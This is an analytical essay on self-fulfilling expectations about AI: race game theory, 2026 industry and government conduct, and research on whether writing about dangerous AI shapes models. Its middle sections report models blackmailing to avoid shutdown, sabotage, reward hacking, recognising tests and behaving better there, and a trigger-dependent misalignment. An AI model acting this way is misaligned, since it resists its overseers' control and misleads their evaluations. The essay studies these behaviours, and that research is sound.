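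Expectations can also stop mattering if mutual racing is dangerous enough. With the 3 restored and mutual racing worth −1 instead of 2, racing is worth 4p − 1. This is always less than the 4p from being careful, so both countries are careful even if they distrust each other. Belief can create a race only between these extremes, much as speculators' beliefs matter only for a currency that is "ripe for attack". Even there, the payoffs determine how much trust the countries need. With mutual racing worth 2 again, if a careful country that faces a racer gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because it can catch up later, the required p falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

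### Which game is the AI contest?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early and influential model of an AI race that is already under way. Each of n teams has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster).

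If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
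|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. The race is more dangerous when teams know something about capability than when they know nothing, because a team takes more risk if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity.

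The model has only one outcome for each set of parameter values, so whether teams are careful or reckless does not depend on which outcome they expect. Mistaken beliefs could still cause harm, because a team that wrongly thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster will take the risks that go with e = 1.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a range of cases in which trust decides whether states race. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a moderate part in who wins. By their formulas, both states race if C is below about 0.76 and pause if C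 is above about 2.16, whatever each expects the other to do. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If luck matters less, so that a head start from cutting corners counts for more, this middle range runs from about 1.6 to 8.9. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues present their model as an advance on Armstrong's because it allows a catastrophe to be worse than a victory is good. This difference is smaller than it seems, because rescaling their payoffs turns a higher C into a lower enmity, e = W/(1 + C). The range where trust matters probably comes more from the all-or-nothing choice between pausing and racing. They also assume that both states know C and agree on it, which leaves out much of what governments disagree about. The paper is a preprint that has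 not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simpler calculation. Let p now be the chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned and causes doom, a loss of D for everyone. Otherwise the winner gains W, and if nobody builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds and its rival does not, the builder's expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best not to build if the other doesn't, and the post concludes that an agreement not to build is feasible in game-theoretic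 terms.

Even when restraint is feasible, it may not be easy. Suppose a country gains W = 1 by winning, loses D = 9 in a disaster and loses 1 if its rival wins. If the risk of disaster is exactly 10%, the country is indifferent between building and waiting even when it is certain that its rival will wait, so the slightest doubt makes it build. If the risk is 20%, waiting is better as long as the chance that the rival also waits is above 44%. That threshold rises to 71% if the loss from defeat is 5 instead of 1. The post correctly notes that fear of losing never turns this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires, and race rhetoric is mostly about how terrible it would be to lose.

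Several analysts agree that the AI race is mainly a problem of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would heighten the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue less convincingly from one of their payoff tables. It gives 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, and they infer that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those payoffs, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better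 if there is any chance that the rival races. Their conclusion holds only if racing alone is strictly worse than mutual restraint, which depends on how dangerous racing is.

A leader's payoffs may also differ from their country's. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that fast progress might let a leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way may face a prisoner's dilemma even if their country does not.

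People can also misjudge the incentives they face. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes between people going fast and incentives that reward going fast, both of which get called a "race". For example, chess champions may play ferociously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In the paper's main image, several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace had made the underlying point in *Time*, writing that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself.

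Her distinction limits what a self-fulfilling belief can do. If everyone believes there is a race, people will hurry, and in that sense there will be one. But the belief can't make AI worth building, and if AI would harm whoever builds it, a rival's haste is no reason to build it too. In a stag hunt, however, a rival's decision to race does make racing the better reply, so a mistaken belief about incentives can eventually make those incentives real.

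### Race rhetoric and what China is doing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated both an AI race and talk of one as sources of risk. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, goes further, claiming that describing the competition as an arms race helps to produce one. *Yellow Techno-Peril* adds that the rhetoric casts the United States and China as opposed civilisations, which makes cooperation harder to imagine.

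American officials cite the race as a reason to move fast. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. These statements fit the first two premises, but they do not show that the belief drives the conduct. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, describes companies that used the same argument to win contracts and resist regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. If companies would have wanted speed and light regulation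 anyway, correcting their picture of China would change less than the self-fulfilling account predicts, though a correction might still sway officials who believed the pitch.

The fourth premise depends on China. Transformer reports that the country's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI once, cautiously, as something to explore. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one effort. Ó hÉigeartaigh says in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI and China is not. These findings are not independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite him.

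However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's announcement of a route to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. China's restraint may also be partly due to a shortage of chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a bet on sheer computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China's current conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips.

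There is little direct evidence for the third premise, that American talk changes Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes the proposed mechanism exactly.

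### Conduct in 2026

In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy of conditional restraint. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong's model similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows, and a player in a stag hunt behaves in a similar way when it doubts the others. If several companies adopt this rule and none has a large lead, none of them pauses, although each might have done so had it expected the others to. But the policy is equally consistent with an accurate belief, since Anthropic's competitors may have been going to continue developing whatever it did.

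In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and that its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The request makes sense in a stag hunt, because people who would slow down if others did need a way to check that the others have. In a prisoner's dilemma, such tools would help only if they came with penalties. The letter followed a security incident involving OpenAI's models, so it was partly a response to an event and not just to a forecast.

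Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, and ETV Bharat took him to imply that the industry did not need to slow down together (2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

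The matched promise is consistent with the companies being in a stag hunt and short of trust, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma might also have agreed to it, because admitting evaluators hurts a company far less than letting a rival overtake it. A matching commitment to coordinate on pace would have been stronger evidence, but Altman expressed agreement without making one.

In the spring, Transformer cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement shows that rivalry has not made all communication impossible. But a channel for incidents is useful even to countries that intend to keep racing, and neither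 government promised to slow down. President Trump said that month that the United States was not going to put on the brakes.

These episodes do not show that an AI race is self-fulfilling, because nobody observed what the same companies and governments would have done if they had held different beliefs about each other. But they are evidence against the strongest version of the race story, in which every actor is committed to speed whatever others say or do.

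### Do warnings feed the race or slow it?

Some critics worry that warnings about AI make matters worse. Warning that AI could soon overpower humanity implies that it could be enormously powerful, which may attract people who hope to control it. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast superintelligence, called for beating China, and said the free world's survival was at stake. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race toward decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

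Some warnings, however, have prompted restraint and so worked as self-defeating expectations. Roussel and colleagues list events that followed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. In the following months, the United States issued an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries issued a declaration at Bletchley Park, and governments set up safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues infer that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which makes a stable moratorium more likely. The trend is less steady than their account suggests, since Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. It is also unclear how much of the activity was due to the warnings and how much to the AI systems themselves.

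The response in September 2026 was faster. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, his post drew more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Cruz had argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better than earlier ones. Public opinion had turned against data centres that year, and the post may have set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

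The stag-hunt calculation suggests why both sides may be right. A warning that racing is likely to end in disaster lowers the value of winning, so each side needs less trust in the other to hold back. A warning that the rival is racing lowers that trust, and a warning that defeat would be unbearable raises the trust needed. Many public statements about AI contain all three warnings. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* finds that races described as existential can create incentives to cooperate, whereas quieter competition over chips, talent and industrial capacity is more closely associated with paths to war.

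### Jobs, share prices and investment

Employers also act on what they expect of AI. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $20,000 more than she produces in her first year and brings in $30,000 in her second, if her job still exists. Hiring her pays only if the job has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving. An employer who sees a 40% chance that AI will take over the job next year expects to get back only $18,000 of the $20,000, and so freezes hiring, even though AI does none of the work today.

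The hiring freeze immediately makes it true that AI is costing young people jobs, but it doesn't change whether AI can do a trainee's work. If it can't, the work piles up and the employer has to start hiring again. Employers then correct their expectations, unless so many firms have stopped training people that experienced workers are hard to find and employers turn to AI because they have no one else.

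It is also unclear whether one firm's freeze encourages others. When some firms stop training, skilled workers become scarcer and trainees more valuable, which gives other firms a reason to keep hiring. But lost wages reduce spending, and investors may reward firms that announce cuts, both of which encourage more freezes. Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI cannot settle the question, because a firm with weak sales may prefer to blame AI. It would be more useful for researchers to ask employers separately about jobs they cut after an AI system took over the tasks and jobs they cut because they expected one to, then check a year later whether the posts had been refilled.

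An expectation about AI can harm a company by lowering its share price, even if nothing about the company has changed. For example, a software firm worth $100 million that needs $20 million from new investors to improve its product would normally give them a sixth of the company. If a widely read scenario about AI first halves the firm's value, it would have to give them two-sevenths. It might then cancel the improvement and lose its customers to AI, as the scenario predicted. Alternatively, the scenario might have drawn attention to a real weakness that investors had overlooked. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing firms that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much outside money they need. If the weakness is real, both kinds of firm should suffer, but if the fall in share prices does the damage, the firms that need to raise money should suffer more.

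Belief and capability are even harder to separate in the case of investment. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly now manages over $1.5 billion. Such investment pays for the computers on which companies train their next models. If more computing power does make models better, the expectation of powerful AI helps to create some of the predicted capability, and we cannot tell from better models whether investors foresaw the progress or paid for it. Sales are also an imperfect guide, because customers may be buying in anticipation too. Contract renewals would be better evidence, provided customers had first measured what the systems do for them.

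Investment can also provoke a reaction that limits it. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch, whose figures Lichtenberg cites. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new sites.

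## Stories about dangerous AI that shape AI systems

In the cases so far, people act on an expectation about AI, as when a government speeds up or an employer stops hiring. An expectation might also take effect through the AI system itself. Language models learn from human writing, including novels about murderous computers, news reports about rogue chatbots and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. If a model learns from this material how an AI is likely to act, and then acts that way, the writing has helped produce the behavior it describes. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) named this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but thinks the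 mechanism is probably real.

### From text to behaviour

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To predict well, it has to learn patterns in how characters behave as well as grammar. If computers in stories usually resist being switched off, the model learns that resistance is a likely continuation when someone tries to switch a computer off, and its "expectation" need not be more than this learned probability.

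Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text as many characters. In post-training, developers teach it to play one of them, a helpful assistant, by showing it good answers and rewarding those of its own that they prefer. Because the assistant is an AI, what the model learned about AIs in pretraining may carry over to it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role. Post-training can override this prior, but most reliably in the kinds of situation that post-training covers. In other situations, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

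Small experiments support the idea that AI models can come to behave as their training text describes them. Transformer reports one in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means cheating on how a task is scored to earn credit for it. Claude models trained on invented documents about Claude's constant cheating cheated more than models trained on documents about its honesty. Further training aimed at the model's conduct removed most of the difference.

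According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4, a commercial model, says that during training the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

Turner notes that the misbehaviour researchers now find closely resembles what people predicted online. He acknowledges that the predictions may simply have been right, or that researchers may mainly find what they look for. It also helps here to ask Biggs's counterfactual question of whether the same model would have behaved differently if it had been trained in the same way on different writing about AI.

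### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) and varied only the training text about AI. The unfiltered model trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which was about 9% of the web text. The other two models each trained on the unfiltered text plus a set of documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One set described AIs choosing harmful actions, and the other described AIs choosing well in similar situations. Both sets included mock research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

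The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues wrote the added documents around 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles, blog posts and podcasts. They held back the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover.

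| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added misalignment text | 51% | 40% |
| Added alignment text | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it spread to the held-out questions. The bad examples raised misaligned choices by six points, to 51%, on the questions they had been written around, and had no effect on the others. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 51% average does not show a general leaning toward harm, though it could hide firm choices that differ from question to question. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so part of the six-point gap may also be chance.

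The filtered model provides better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some damage. But the filter removed favourable and neutral discussion as well as stories about dangerous AI, so the fall from 45% to 31% does not show how much those stories contributed.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When a prompt also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on added misalignment text now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they added such text only late in base training, however, they found increases in misalignment that lasted through post-training. The effect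 of a story about a dangerous AI may therefore depend on when it appears in training, and may even be the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The questions also measure only which action a model chooses for an "AI assistant" in a single step. A model that picks the right answer might still act badly during a long task, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to test on such tasks.

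OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested a sample of the same documents on a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained extensively on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

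On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In most of the more realistic chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The version trained on bad examples did best on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour later. If that is right, the topic of the text mattered more than whether the AI in it behaved well, and the self-fulfilling account would not explain the results. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

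### The blackmail tests

The best-known behaviour that researchers have tried to explain in this way is blackmail, which AI systems attempted in a fictional scenario that Anthropic used as a test. In the scenario, an AI system reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut it down or replace it, and that the same employee is having an affair. The system can accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

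Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three explanations that Anthropic considered for Claude's behaviour:

- The training meant to make Claude well behaved was accidentally rewarding such conduct.
- Claude had carried over a bad habit from other training, such as training in practical skills.
- Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude returned to expectations from pretraining.

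Kutasov and colleagues now think gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, but the blackmail test gave the model control of tools such as email. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character might.

One piece of evidence comes from a related test that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct to the Claude character, and the model lost some of that good conduct when it played a different character.

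Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the earlier expectations directly. They trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In the largest version of this experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% comes from an experimental model with little safety training, so it is not comparable with the 96% for Opus 4. In a similar experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and related misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefits of the documents about the constitution persisted after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

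Other methods reduced misconduct without using stories. Examples of Claude refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the average misconduct rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got results at least as good with a small set of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives careful advice.

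Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Transformer reports that in some evaluations Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more than 80% of the time, while Sonnet 4 recognised a test less than 10% of the time. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere.

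### Did fiction cause the blackmail?

Many readers saw a simpler version of these findings. Euronews ran the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), and Futurism accused the company of blaming the internet at large. Anthropic had invited this reading by naming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" on X as the original source of the behavior.

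The technical post makes a different claim, about why the behaviour survived training. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, and none of their experiments isolates that step. The name swap shows where safety training became somewhat less effective, but not where the behaviour it failed to prevent came from. Good stories reduced blackmail, but this does not prove that bad stories caused it, since careful advice about users' dilemmas reduced it too. To test the claim in the headline, Anthropic would have to train a Claude model without the dark stories and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. The closest existing test is the filtered model in Tice and colleagues' study, but that was a small model answering multiple-choice questions.

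The evidence against the idea that models learn misconduct from training in practical skills is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues reject this idea partly because misconduct did not rise during reinforcement learning, but their experiment used tasks aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's experiment did train the model on mathematics and coding, and behaviour improved during training on every chat test except blackmail. AI Futures Project expects this kind of training to matter more and more because it rewards success at hard problems and may teach a model to treat rules as obstacles.

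Blackmail may also have been an obvious way to do what the prompt asked. In one sample that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model, told to serve American interests, reasons that it cannot do so once it has been shut down and that the affair gives it leverage. A science fiction writer who read the Transformer article argues that fictional AIs resist shutdown because resistance is useful for almost any goal, and that real ones might resist for the same reason. The stories would then be correct predictions rather than self-fulfilling ones. The similar rates across five companies' models fit either explanation, because the models were trained on much of the same internet text and faced the same incentives in the test.

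The most defensible conclusion is that Claude's safety training did not cover the situation, and that at least part of the model's behavior probably came from pretraining. Fiction may have contributed, along with news, research papers and writing about how people behave when cornered.

### Human expectation or machine intent?

Self-fulfilling misalignment only loosely fits Merton's idea of a false belief that comes true because people act on it. It is enough for someone to write the idea down in text used to train a model, even if nobody believes it or acts on it. A novelist, for example, can invent a murderous computer without thinking that real ones will be like it.

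The result also looks just like machine intent. The Next Web (2026) presents the explanation as reassuringly simple, since a model that matched a pattern from its training data is less mysterious than one with real goals. But that explanation doesn't help the person who receives the threat. The distinction between playing a role and having a goal is also less sharp than it seems, because a goal, in the sense used here, only has to persist as circumstances change, wherever it came from. A model that continues a thriller may drop its scheme as soon as the scene changes, in which case it has no such goal. But a model that convincingly plays a patient schemer has to pursue the schemer's ends for as long as the role lasts.

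Researchers can test whether a model is pursuing a settled goal or playing a role by changing the framing while keeping the threat of replacement the same. A model with a settled goal should behave similarly under any name and in any style of story. The name swap suggests that Sonnet 4's behavior depended partly on the role, although one such change is not enough to rule out a goal.

The goal test therefore gives a mixed result. The harm passes the goodwill test, because the writers and developers may all have meant well. But the harm may well depend on a tendency in the machine that nobody intended. If that tendency amounts to a goal, the last step toward the harm is ordinary misalignment. Collective expectation then helps explain why the machine has the goal, but the goal still explains the harm.

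The process could also reinforce itself, since reports of the blackmail tests are now in the text that later models learn from. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models pretrained before the scenario was published, so their pretraining data could not have included it. Developers of newer models cannot be sure of this. For the effect to grow, each model's bad behaviour would have to generate enough text to make the next model behave even worse. That seems unlikely with current training methods, because adding text about misalignment has had weak and sometimes reversed effects, but nobody has measured this over several generations of models.

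### Should public warnings change?

AI Futures Project rejects the argument that people should keep quiet about dangerous AI because stories about it could make AI more dangerous. It heard this complaint about its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It replies that one more story adds almost nothing to the thousands already online, while a public warning may lead people to prepare. It also argues that nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing the subject, and that AI companies can change their training data if the effect proves serious. It adds that if the safety of a superintelligence depended on such details of its training data, people would already have failed.

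Its other main argument, that post-training matters much more than pretraining, has held up less well. It observed that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. One commenter replied that a model might still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations post-training had not covered, which is close to what Kutasov and colleagues later concluded. But their work shows that better post-training can close such gaps. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) similarly found that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the areas covered in training.

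The case for not discussing dangerous AI is weaker still if adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding good examples reduced misaligned choices to 9%, compared with 31% for filtering out bad ones, and doing both was about as effective as adding good examples alone. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model that has never read about such situations has no example of how to refuse the harmful action, so some discussion of what could go wrong may help prevent misaligned choices. Average scores on tests of general ability fell slightly, by two to four percentage points.

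OpenAI's results call for caution, because the same examples helped its model little except on questions close to the training text. Anthropic had more success with documents that describe a specific character and explain its reasons, followed by safety training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on first. Good examples may therefore work best when later training builds on them.

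Good stories may also conceal the effect of bad ones. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's account of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes behaved well in general, but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. If mixing good stories with bad ones has a similar effect, a model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad stories, so developers would need to test it in those situations too.

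The case for care is stronger with some technical material. The Claude 4 incident involved transcripts of a particular model's deception, which a later version of that model could more easily take as a description of itself than a film about robots. Detailed accounts of how companies monitor their systems could help a misaligned model avoid detection, even if they did nothing to make it misaligned. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for removing discussion of security measures from training data, so that a misaligned model would have to work out how to evade them and might make mistakes that people could catch. Researchers could label both kinds of material when they publish it, so that developers could leave it out of training while people could still read it.

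## Collective unwisdom: how groups of people and AI systems go wrong together

Companies train their language models on much of the same text, so the models may share mistakes as well as ideas about how an AI behaves. This matters when people use several models to check each other, or when many people consult the same one. The result can be "collective unwisdom", a term with no settled definition. Here it means that a group reaches a worse judgement or outcome than its members' information and aims would allow. For example, a jury is collectively unwise if it convicts an innocent person even though most jurors privately noticed a hole in the evidence, but not if it convicts because every witness lied.

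The term plays on the "wisdom of the crowd", the finding that the average of many independent estimates is often very accurate. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, states it strongly, saying that the average is typically more accurate than any single member's estimate. What always holds is weaker:

(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)²

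The squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150, the average is 110. Its squared error is 100, while the members' mean squared error is about 967, although the member who guessed 100 still did better than the average. If they guess 130, 140 and 150, the average has a squared error of 1,600 and the members' mean is about 1,667, so averaging barely reduces the error. Moore (2016), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, calls this a "dumb" crowd and notes that its average beats only about half of its members.

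A group can go wrong through shared error, copying or pressure to conform. In a shared error, members separately reach the same wrong answer because they have the same bias or rely on the same source. When people copy, they treat others' choices as evidence and stop using their own evidence. Under pressure to conform, people go along with the majority whatever they believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, for instance, participants answered very easy questions about the length of lines. When everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time.

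The remedies differ too. Asking everybody separately before they talk prevents copying and conformity, but doesn't correct an error they already share. A secret ballot after the discussion helps people who were afraid to disagree, but not people who copied, because they now believe the wrong answer.

### Eleven judges

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much a majority vote can add. If n judges (an odd number) decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

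P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If p is above ½, P rises toward 1 as the group grows, and if p is below ½, it falls toward 0. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that judges vote independently. The table shows what happens when some of the eleven judges follow the advice of the same source, which is itself right 60% of the time.

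| Eleven judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 75% |
| Three share a source, eight are independent | 70% |
| Five share a source, six are independent | 62% |
| All share one source | 60% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 25% |

Even a minority of judges who share a source can remove most of the benefit. When the five judges' source is right, the majority will be right if at least one of the other six is, which is nearly certain. When the source is wrong, all six have to be right, which happens less than 5% of the time.

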